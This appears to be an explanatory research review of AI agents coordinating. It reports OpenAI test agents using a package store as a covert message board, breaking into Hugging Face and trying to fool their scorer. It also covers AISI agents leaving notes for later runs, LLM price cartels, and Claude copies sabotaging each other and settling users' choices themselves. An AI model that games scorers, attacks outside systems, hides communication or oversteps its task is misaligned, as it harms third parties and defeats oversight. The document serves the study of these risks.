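| Because another agent had assigned the work, or as part of a division of labour | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to hack | 25 |
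| To help peers or the group | 21 |

About 60% of the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or records of other runs. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. Taken at face value, they suggest that most agents joined because they thought the attack would help with their tests. Only about one in five gave helping others as a reason, although agents often said elsewhere on the board that they wanted to help. METR found that they usually shared their discoveries and rarely asked for anything in return.

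Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anderson argues that such reasoning helped bad behaviour spread among agents. But he points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. The agents on the board were therefore not a random sample, and they may have used their peers' behaviour to justify something they were inclined to do anyway. The records can show that an agent read a message and then joined the attack, but not what it would have done without it.

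A few agents held back. One recognized the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent. A third agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the agent that had proposed it accepted the veto. In this case, the agents' own rules prevented some harm, although the agents were already using a computer they had broken into.

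None of the agents tried to alert a human. METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting the problem wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

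On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's systems, where agents had again gained administrator rights. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began to stop the tests. The next day, they found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face recognized two of the logins from its own investigation, and the two companies realized they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

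Agents had used the second board for eleven days by then. A later group rediscovered it after most of the early users had stopped, and picked up the habit of signing messages.

The alerts on 27 June and 19 July and the outage on 4 July came from side effects of the agents' activity, rather than from a system that looked for communication between agents. But OpenAI had evidence of the first board more than a month before the attack, so part of the difficulty was recognizing what the evidence meant. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

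### Which safeguards were missing

OpenAI wanted to measure the most that its models could do, so it ran the tests without several safeguards that it uses in its products:

- The filters that detect and block dangerous hacking requests were off.
- The agents didn't have the standard instructions that tell models to stay within bounds.
- No second model reviewed risky actions before the agents carried them out.

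Anderson writes that OpenAI intentionally disabled monitoring systems for these tests, but OpenAI's report suggests that it deliberately removed only the filters. OpenAI had monitored agents' written reasoning mainly in internal coding work and had never fully extended that monitoring to research tests like these. General security monitoring stayed on and produced the alerts.

OpenAI says that the reasoning monitor it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company already understood the incident when it made this assessment. METR didn't examine the claim because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope of its investigation.

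### What the investigators could not establish

The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI erased the first board, so the account of how that board developed depends almost entirely on OpenAI. They didn't study how training produced the behaviour. They couldn't run the internal model themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the removed details weren't important to its conclusions.

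The records of the second board are much more complete. The investigators chose 100 messages at random and identified the agent behind 99 of them. They estimate they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, with the rest missing because some transcripts had gaps or ended early. OpenAI estimates that the main board contained at least 95% of the messages that agents exchanged through the store. Some agents also shared files through outside services.

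A more serious limit is that the investigators couldn't read most of this material. They had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had taken part in the attack, do much of the analysis because many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. METR reports that its AI analysts made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. The investigators didn't catch the model lying but aren't confident they would have noticed.

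Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, later called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI, according to the September 2026 forum post *How good are slop-vestigators*. The post describes tests of how well AI models investigate such incidents, in which the best models covered at most 51% of the expected findings. It also mentions that researchers had found another message board used by OpenAI agents, on a little-known German wiki.

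These problems affect some findings more than others. The existence of the board, the number of messages and the quoted exchanges come fairly directly from the records. The agents' motives and the coordinator's share of assignments depend much more on AI classification. How much the agents gained by working together is also uncertain. METR believes they reached some goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability couldn't have reached alone, but it ran no experiment to test this. The agents never found the general way around the scorer that they were looking for.

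### A smaller case in Britain

Agents also coordinated, though on a much smaller scale, in hacking challenges run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI ran the challenges 122 times with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took actions against real people or organizations between 25 and 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

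One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using accounts and files it had created. Agents in later runs found and used these. Anderson identifies the agents as copies of Mythos 5 and counts this as unsanctioned coordination, like the OpenAI case but less serious.

Here the agents could reach each other much more easily. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, so they could use a public website instead of an internal store. It had also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking, and it had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. On 28 July, its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test computer, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

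Some of these tasks also contained mistakes that led agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so these mistakes can't be the whole explanation. AISI's public summary reports that later agents reused what an earlier one had left, but it doesn't describe any conversation between them, coordinator or division of work. Agents in separate runs may be able to help each other just by leaving something useful where the next agent will find it.

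## Can AI agents coordinate without sending each other messages?

AI agents can coordinate without messages if they can see what the others do. In simulated markets, simple programs that saw only each other's past prices learned to keep prices high and to punish a rival that cut its prices. Copies of one AI model may make the same choice even when they can't see each other. This can look like coordination, but it requires no influence between them.

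### Why rivals might hold back

Suppose two shops sell the same drink, which costs each of them $1. Every day 100 customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match, and nobody will pay more than $2. If both shops charge $2, each makes a profit of $50 a day. If one shop drops its price to $1.99, it gets all the customers and makes $99. The other shop then has a reason to charge $1.98, and so on until the price is close to $1 and neither makes much. Economists call this a Bertrand game.

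Both shops would earn more by staying at $2, and competing every day makes this possible. If undercutting on Monday leads to a price war on Tuesday, the shop that cut its price earns about $99 over the two days instead of $100, so even a one-day price war is just enough to make undercutting unprofitable. This is a case of tacit collusion, because the shops don't have to discuss it. Each only has to see the other's price and expect a cut to provoke another cut.

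Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, measure how far sellers have got with an index:

(observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what a seller earns when each seller charges the price that earns it the most in a single round, given the others' prices. Monopoly profit is what it earns when the sellers set prices together to maximize their total profit. If these are 10 and 30, and a seller earns 24, the index is (24 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.7, meaning the seller has gained 70% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring. Competitive profit is above zero in this example because rival products usually differ a little, so a seller doesn't lose every customer to a slightly cheaper rival.

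### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Calvano and colleagues let two simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each product cost 1 to make, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The programs chose from 15 prices covering slightly more than this range. They saw only the two prices from the previous round, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. Like the predators on Atif and Atif's grid, each program learned with a table of values, which had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round it updated one of them:

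new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much the future counts. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95.

The last term lets a program learn to keep its price high. Suppose that undercutting raises this round's profit from 0.30 to 0.35, but starts a price war that lowers the best value in the next situation from 6.0 to 5.8. Undercutting is then worth 0.35 + 0.95 × 5.8 = 5.86, which is less than the 0.30 + 0.95 × 6.0 = 6.00 from keeping the price high.

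The programs first chose prices at random, then did so less and less often. Nobody told them to collude, and they had no way to communicate except through their prices. Over 1,000 runs, the average index was 0.85. With other learning settings, it ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. Adding sellers weakened the effect, but the index was still 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

The programs coordinated differently from run to run. Both settled on the same constant price in only a little over a quarter of the runs. In the others, they charged different prices, cycled through prices, or both. The outcome of a particular run was therefore hard to forecast, as with the levers in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

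### Forcing one seller to cut its price

High prices alone don't prove that sellers are colluding, because the programs that set them may have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak in which programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits also kept prices above the competitive level. Such programs can't punish a rival or be deterred by punishment, so their high prices were probably a mistake.

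To rule this out, Calvano and colleagues let the programs finish learning, then forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other program followed its learned policy throughout, and the first returned to its own learned policy in the next round.

The second program punished the cut by lowering its own price in the next round. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, it lowered its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The punishment made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3–4%.

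After a small forced cut, both programs charged even less than the cut price before they recovered. This makes sense as a punishment, since a simple drift back to their usual prices would not be expected to include a further drop.

The researchers also removed the conditions that make punishment possible. When the programs gave future profits much less weight (δ = 0.35), the index fell to 0.16, and as much as 0.12 of that could come from the coarse list of prices. Programs with no memory of past prices earned only a little more than competitive profits. The high prices therefore seem to depend on each program's ability to react to the other's past behaviour.

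### Would this happen in a real market?

One objection is that the programs learned very slowly. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take eight years if a shop changed its prices every five minutes. But profits started to rise much earlier, and a company could train its program in a simulator before using it.

Training in a simulator may not help much, because each pair of programs learns its own way of coordinating. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then rose almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. The Hanabi players from separate runs also played badly together, but the pricing programs could keep learning after they met.

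The simulated market was also much simpler than most real ones. Random changes in demand lowered the index to between 0.70 and 0.80, depending on the size of the changes. When a competitor entered and left at random, the index fell below 0.60, punishments became mild, and cutting the price was often profitable. The study didn't test sellers whose costs change without their rivals knowing. A price cut by such a seller might only reflect lower costs, so its rivals would have to guess whether to punish it.

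Real sellers do use pricing software. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the vendors had automated their prices by 2015. But companies rarely reveal how their software works, and outsiders usually don't know the costs and demand needed to calculate the index.

Some evidence from real markets points to benefits. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, cites studies suggesting that landlords' pricing software makes rents follow the market more closely, which can lower them in a downturn. Some economic models also suggest that better forecasts encourage cartel members to cheat when they expect high demand. Neither point rules out collusion, since rents can fall in a recession and still be higher than they would be under competition. The simulations show that programs can learn to collude by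 themselves, but they don't show how often this happens in practice.

A regulator could learn more by testing the software. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a company's pricing program and run it in a simulation of its industry. They could then force a price cut in the simulation and watch how the program responds, which they can't do with human managers.

### Language models that agreed on a price floor

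Language models are trained on text about price wars and cartels, so they don't have to discover the advantages of high prices by trial and error. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games with three to eight agents. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each was told to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, one agent suggested in the first round that they coordinate, because "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

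Anthropic then removed every direct communication channel. The agents could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched those prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too.

The result without a private channel is harder to interpret because competing sellers with equal costs should also end up charging the same price. The evidence for collusion therefore depends on how high the price was. If the wholesale price is 10 and every agent charges 10.01, their prices match but they make almost no profit. Anthropic doesn't report the agents' profits or a test in which it forced one agent to cut its price. The experiment shows that agents can align their prices through a public list, but it is weaker evidence of collusion than the explicit agreements or the punishments that Calvano and colleagues observed.

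### Cartels in the vending-machine business

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the AI testing company Andon Labs, each agent manages its own vending machine at the same location as its rivals. Futurism reported that this leads to price wars. The agents can also email each other, so the simulation tests coordination with messages.

In a test in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. The models knew each other only by pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately lowered its own price to $2.14.

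As in the two-shop example, Sol had an incentive to undercut, since giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin might win it customers from both competitors. The email made it easy to agree on a price but gave Sol no reason to stick to it. The programs in Calvano and colleagues' market never sent each other messages, yet their high prices lasted because each had learned that a price cut would cost it money.

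Models differ in how readily they form cartels. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price-fixing when it competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, as NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* also reports. Even if the two models were equally likely to collude, 12 runs each would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten.

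Training seems to explain part of the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 was trained in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Opus 4.8, reports that this training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic therefore removed the training for the new version.

Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but earned less. In the single-player version of the simulation, it finished the year with $5,787 or $2,992, depending on its effort setting, compared with $7,971 and $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the lower earnings to the new model being easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

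Anderson writes that illegal cartels and the other misconduct disappeared once Anthropic removed this training. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still formed price cartels, though less often than earlier models. Andon Labs found no cases of the deception and power-seeking it had seen before. The training may have made cartels more common, but it can't be their only cause, because the price floor in the July test came from an OpenAI model that hadn't gone through Anthropic's training.

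### Copies that make the same choice

Agents may also act alike because they are copies of one model in the same situation. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started building a computer game together at the same time. Each had to name its branch, a separate line of work on the shared code. Eighteen of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

Copies of a language model can choose the same name without influencing each other. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and copies with the same instructions start with the same probabilities. If the model chooses a particular name 60% of the time, we should expect about 18 of 30 copies to choose it, even if they run on unconnected computers.

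The same thing happened with fiction when Anthropic asked agents to write short stories on any subject. Several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Even a title this specific is not evidence that the agents were in contact if the model tends to produce it anyway.

Agents that behave alike can cause harm even when they aren't colluding. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. They had no other way to coordinate, and they soon ran programs that asked for access 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Asking more often may help a single agent get ahead, but if every agent does it, the system clogs up. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players do better if both cooperate but each can gain by betraying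 the other, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time.

Similarity between agents hurts coordination in the loose-ball game, where the robots have to do different things, but it can help in a pricing game, where all the sellers can gain by doing the same thing. Copies of the same agent could in principle reach a high price without seeing any prices, if each reasoned that the others would reach the same conclusion. Banning messages or hiding prices would not prevent this.

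This problem may grow as models improve. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and the stronger Mythos Preview behaved more consistently across different versions of the same situation than less capable Claude models did. Consistency makes one agent easier to predict, but if one copy makes a mistake, the others are more likely to make it too. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models.

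### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) describes a study in *Science Advances* that separates agents' influence on one another from their likeness to one another unusually well. The researchers had posted an earlier version as *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024).

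Each agent supports one of two options with meaningless names, such as "k" and "z". At the start, half of the group supports each option. The simulation then repeats these steps:

- It picks one agent at random.
- It shows that agent a list of all the others, under random names, with the option each one supports.
- It asks the agent which option it wants to support, and records the answer.

The agents have no memory of earlier steps. They get no reward for agreeing, and the instructions don't ask them to follow the majority. The simulation ends when everyone agrees or the time runs out, usually after each agent has chosen about ten times.

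If every agent preferred the letter "k", they would all end up supporting it without paying attention to each other. De Marzo and colleagues therefore swapped the two options' names at random during the simulation. A preference for "k" then favours different options at different steps, so it can't lead the group to a lasting agreement. This didn't work when the options were "yes" and "no", because the models' preference for "yes" was too strong.

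The researchers describe the agents' tendency to follow the majority with a single number β, which they call the majority force. The chance that an agent chooses the first option is approximately

P = ½ × [tanh(β × m) + 1]

where m is the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Suppose 60 of 100 agents support the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent chooses that option with a probability of 55%, so the majority tends to shrink. If β is 3, the probability is 77% and the majority tends to grow.

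A lasting majority requires β to be above 1. Complete agreement requires a higher β, because a few agents keep choosing the other option by chance. The threshold for complete agreement is about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. For most models β also falls as the group grows, so each model has a group size beyond which complete agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

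The evidence for agreement among 1,000 agents is weaker than the headline implies. In the earlier version of the paper, the GPT-4 Turbo result comes from a single run, and the Claude result comes from measuring β. The evidence for smaller groups is stronger. With 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so we can infer little about current models from their limits.

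The instructions described the other agents as "friends", which might have encouraged conformity. The researchers tried other wordings, including "people", and found little or no difference for the most advanced models.

The agents influenced each other only through their visible choices. They didn't have to divide work or resist a wrong majority, and Öz notes that the results don't show that the agents intended to cooperate. But Giordano De Marzo, one of the researchers, warns that conformity could lead agents that behave well individually into harmful behaviour as a group.

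### How to tell influence from likeness

The most direct test is to run the same agents in isolation. If about 18 of 30 copies still choose the same branch name when they can't see each other's work, their similarity is enough to explain the result. If only five do, contact probably accounts for the rest. The isolated runs give investigators a null model that includes whatever the copies have in common, which shuffling the records of their actions may not.

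In a pricing game, investigators also have to distinguish collusion from ordinary competition, because a competitor may respond to a price cut as well. They can combine isolation with a forced price cut:

| Explanation for matching prices | If the agents can't see each other's prices | If one agent has to cut its price for one round |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness between copies | Prices still match, at the same level | The others keep their prices |
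| Ordinary competition | Prices stay close to the competitive level | The others may follow, but prices were already low |
| Tacit collusion | Prices fall once agents learn that nobody can detect a cut | The others cut their prices for a while, then return to the high price |

The agents may collude partly because they are alike and partly because they respond to each other. Copies might find it easier to collude because each responds to a price cut in the way the others expect. Calvano and colleagues raise a similar possibility for their programs, which all learned by the same method. Investigators could test this by replacing some of the copies with models from other developers while keeping the costs, instructions and price list the same. If prices then fell, that would mean being alike had helped the agents collude, even if they were also responding to each other.

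## Which findings from self-play hold for deployed AI agents?

The games are a fairly good guide to when deployed AI agents will coordinate, but a poor guide to how quickly they will do so or what form it will take. In both the games and deployment, agents coordinated when they could gain from it, could affect each other, and had enough attempts to find a way. But game-playing agents learn by adjusting their networks over millions of episodes, while language-model agents can read a message and act on it within minutes.

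### What the two settings have in common

Hiders have a common incentive because the designers gave them a team reward. OpenAI's agents each had their own test to pass, but they had an unplanned reason to help each other, because many of them had impossible tasks and a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. An agent also lost little by sharing a discovery, since one agent's success didn't lower another's score. METR found only a few cases of agents trading favours, and didn't notice any agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

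Both groups also used a feature for something other than its intended purpose. The simulator let players push themselves along because they were spheres without legs, and seekers used this to ride on boxes. OpenAI's agents used the package store, which was meant for installing software, to leave messages.

The number of attempts matters because a tactic can be very unlikely for any one agent. Suppose only one agent in 10,000 would think of leaving a message in the store. The chance that at least one of 20,000 agents does so is

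1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 0.86

A trial with 100 agents would have only a 1% chance of showing it.

The settings differ in how a tactic spreads once an agent discovers it. In self-play, a seeker that rides a box once changes the network only slightly, so seekers have to succeed many times before they use the tactic regularly. On the message board, one agent could post a working method and hundreds of others could copy it.

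| | Players in hide-and-seek | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reason to cooperate** | A team reward | Separate scores, but a common obstacle |
| **Connection** | They see each other and move the same objects | A shared package store |
| **Knowledge at the start** | None | Language, human examples and earlier training |
| **How a tactic spreads** | Repeated rewards change the network | Agents read about it and copy it |
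| **Opponents** | A team that keeps adapting | No opposing team |

### Can language-model agents coordinate at a first meeting?

Language gives agents many conventions that they don't have to learn from each other, so an agent that reads HOLD on a message board can guess what it means. On 8 July, 53 agents were using the main message board within three hours of the first request for help posted there. By contrast, the Hanabi players from separate training runs misread each other's hints.

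But the agents may have had more practice than this suggests. According to OpenAI, copies of the internal research model had trained while agents were using the earlier message board. OpenAI's later review found that agents in training had sometimes written notes into shared systems, often as reminders to themselves. Other agents found these notes, inferred that they weren't alone, and began to collaborate, and training then reinforced the behaviour.

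OpenAI had therefore unintentionally trained agents that could affect each other's success. This makes the case more like self-play than it first appears, although the agents weren't opponents. OpenAI doesn't report how many copies came across notes in training, so we can't tell how much of the speed on 8 July came from practice rather than a general ability to read and write.

Language also doesn't guarantee good teamwork. Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a computer game together over 12 hours. In groups of 80, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but most never became part of the game. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on each other's files and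 got most of their changes accepted. Giving the agents fixed roles or a chief executive made little difference.

Sharing a useful fact is easier than building something whose parts depend on each other. This may be why OpenAI's agents spread logins and methods so well, while their rules for managing shared files sometimes failed.

The message board also produced something like an autocurriculum. Crowding led agents to create mailboxes, and a case of mistaken identity led them to sign their messages. These changes took a little over four days, with no further training. In hide-and-seek, the comparable steps took between 10 million and 270 million episodes. However, the message-board agents were solving problems they had created themselves rather than responding to an opponent.

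### Do the agents have to be copies of each other?

Baker and colleagues examined a version of this question by giving each hide-and-seek player its own network. The players still went through all six stages but needed more experience. Sharing a network therefore wasn't necessary, but it sped up the process because every player benefited from what any of them learned.

The separate networks in this test had trained together from the start, so each had adapted to the others. Training also used information about the arena that the players couldn't see. The test therefore doesn't show that agents can coordinate with partners they haven't trained with. The lever and Hanabi experiments suggest that training together matters more than having identical networks, because agents from different runs failed to coordinate even though they had learned by the same method.

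Language models from different companies share some history because they learned from human writing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace. In 2025, four agents, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, were organizing an event. o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

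The agents in this case coordinated on a mistake, and using different models didn't prevent it. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question has three equally tempting wrong answers, two unrelated models that both get it wrong would agree only a third of the time. Different models therefore share many mistakes, and identical copies probably share more.

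Nearly all the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack were copies of the internal model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so a second model could take part. But METR doesn't say how many copies of each model OpenAI started, so we can't tell from these shares which model was more likely to join.

### What happens when copies get contradictory tasks?

Copies of the same model can also compete against each other, as in hide-and-seek, where hiders and seekers normally run on the same network. Anthropic found something similar with language models in an experiment inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use.

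Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model access to a machine running a Python program. Each copy had four hours to rewrite the program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its Rust program as TypeScript so that a rival's script would not shut it down.

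Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by outcome. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a solution. The fourth group was the runs that never settled.

| Model | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 98% of runs ended in a truce, some after one agent had first locked out the others |
| Mythos Preview | Most runs settled within two hours, some by force at first and then by truce |
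| Opus 4.8 | Most runs settled within two hours |
| Opus 4.6 | Most runs ended by force or never settled |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Most runs ended by force or never settled |

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in about 118 of 120 runs, but Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often locked out the other agents before resolving the conflict. A more capable agent can do more damage before it changes course.

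Hiders and seekers can't both gain from a truce, but the three Claude agents could resolve their conflict by explaining it to each other and asking a person to decide. They did this in many of the successful runs, where they also apologized and removed their malicious code.

In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents settled the matter themselves by holding a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then gave up the tasks their users had assigned them. The truce ended the sabotage, but it was also unintended coordination, because the agents made a choice that belonged to the users.

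### Why did the agents coordinate in 2026?

One explanation is that OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams. Its newest models learn to divide a job among several copies and share information through an official collaboration tool. OpenAI believes this habit carried over to situations where the tool was switched off.

The training records give this some support. In one of the runs that produced the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. A general habit of teamwork could explain the increase, but so could the rewards agents earned from the information. OpenAI doesn't report training a similar model without the collaboration tool, which would help separate these explanations.

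Anderson would worry less about a side effect of team training than about a general strategy that models learn because it helps them succeed. He points out that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also left each other accounts and instructions in the British tests. He thinks Anthropic probably uses similar team training, but this is unconfirmed.

Another explanation is that the agents badly wanted a high score and had no legitimate way to get one. Of the tasks on the board, 93% came from the 198 that no model had ever solved, and only 7% from the other 700. Per task, that makes an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

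(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents also spend longer on tasks they can't solve, which gives them more time to find the board. The figure therefore combines the effects of an impossible task and a long search.

OpenAI found that training had rewarded this kind of search. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a way to write files to the place where the library was stored, and used this to reach and copy the original. Another had to set a social media post's edit time to a particular value, which the website didn't allow. It took full control of the machine and changed the time. Both agents earned a reward, and such behaviour became more common as training went on.

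This explains why agents looked for ways around their tasks, but not why they helped each other. It also doesn't explain every case, since agents in the British tests sometimes broke the rules even when they could have solved the task properly.

The remaining explanation is that bad ideas spread from agent to agent. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face joined only after one of them had shown that the attack worked, and some gave their peers' participation as a reason. But the demonstration also gave the others useful information, because a proven attack is more likely to succeed than an untested one. And among the reasons METR classified, an interest in the scorer was far more common than a wish to help others.

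An experiment could separate these effects. Some agents would learn from a technical document that the attack works, and others would learn it from messages by agents already taking part. If both groups joined the attack equally often, the information alone could explain the spread. Anderson cites research that has so far found it easy to reduce the risk of harmful ideas spreading between agents, although he suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

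The three explanations are compatible. An impossible task can make an agent search, team training can lead it to leave a note, and the replies can draw in other agents. OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. How much each contributes matters mainly for deciding what to fix, since removing impossible tasks wouldn't help much if agents also exchange answers to tasks that are hard but possible.

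In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, agents were less than one hundredth as likely to break into its systems when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. This suggests that ordinary use is much safer than the July tests. However, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and they measured break-ins rather than messages.

### Did anyone see it coming?

Anderson writes that all of this was anticipated. Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no individual agent has. He also cites warnings in a paper on multi-agent security about "rogue swarms" and attackers who split a harmful job among several agents.

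These warnings were right about the kind of danger, but as Anderson quotes them, they included no probability, date or location. Someone who took them seriously would have had good reason to check what AI agents could read from and write to, but not to single out a package store at OpenAI. The accuracy of the warnings is also hard to judge, because a year without an incident wouldn't have proved them wrong.

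Leibo and colleagues' 2019 paper on autocurricula is less directly related to these events. It describes how learners can keep setting each other new problems, of which hide-and-seek soon became a striking example. But the theory doesn't predict which problems will arise, and it is little help in predicting cooperation between agents that aren't competing.

Baker and colleagues predicted more specifically in 2019 that judging agents by watching them would become intractable as environments grew. Seven years later, METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to read and had to leave most of the work to AI.

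The details can surprise even people who study these risks. One of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "an absolutely wild incident" and devoted a section to what was surprising about it.

Tests of single agents could have revealed part of the problem by showing that agents probe their surroundings when stuck and cheat when they can. A researcher could also have left a fake message in the store and watched whether an agent answered it. This would have taken little effort, but it would have shown only whether agents would join a group, not what the group would do.

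The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and shut down, so no agent could watch its own scorer, however long it worked. Agents on the board got around this by leaving behind scripts that would post a message when the scorer ran. One script revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. A lone agent would have gained nothing from such a script, because it would have shut down before the message was posted.

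A group can also do much worse than its members. In another Anthropic experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private information that pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so only 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so testing agents individually would have made the groups look far more reliable than they were.

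### The case against learning from games

A sceptic could argue that the self-play games add nothing here, because a shared incentive, a way to interact and many attempts are general conditions that also explain cheating in schools and price-fixing between companies. Someone who had never heard of the hide-and-seek experiments could have predicted the message board by imagining a thousand students taking an impossible exam in rooms with a common noticeboard. That comparison would also have suggested mailboxes and signatures, which nothing in hide-and-seek suggests.

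A sceptic could add that the examples are selective. Researchers remember box surfing because it was surprising, while simulated footballers took tens of billions of training steps to learn to pass. Most of the numbers from games also don't apply to deployed agents. The 270 million episodes before box surfing can't be used to estimate how long a company can run its agents before they find a new way to communicate.

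Agents in ordinary use may also take much less initiative than players in a game. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, long-term memory and the ability to run commands, and let twenty researchers try to break them for two weeks. People initiated most of the agents' actions. The agents could schedule work for themselves but rarely did, and they usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own.

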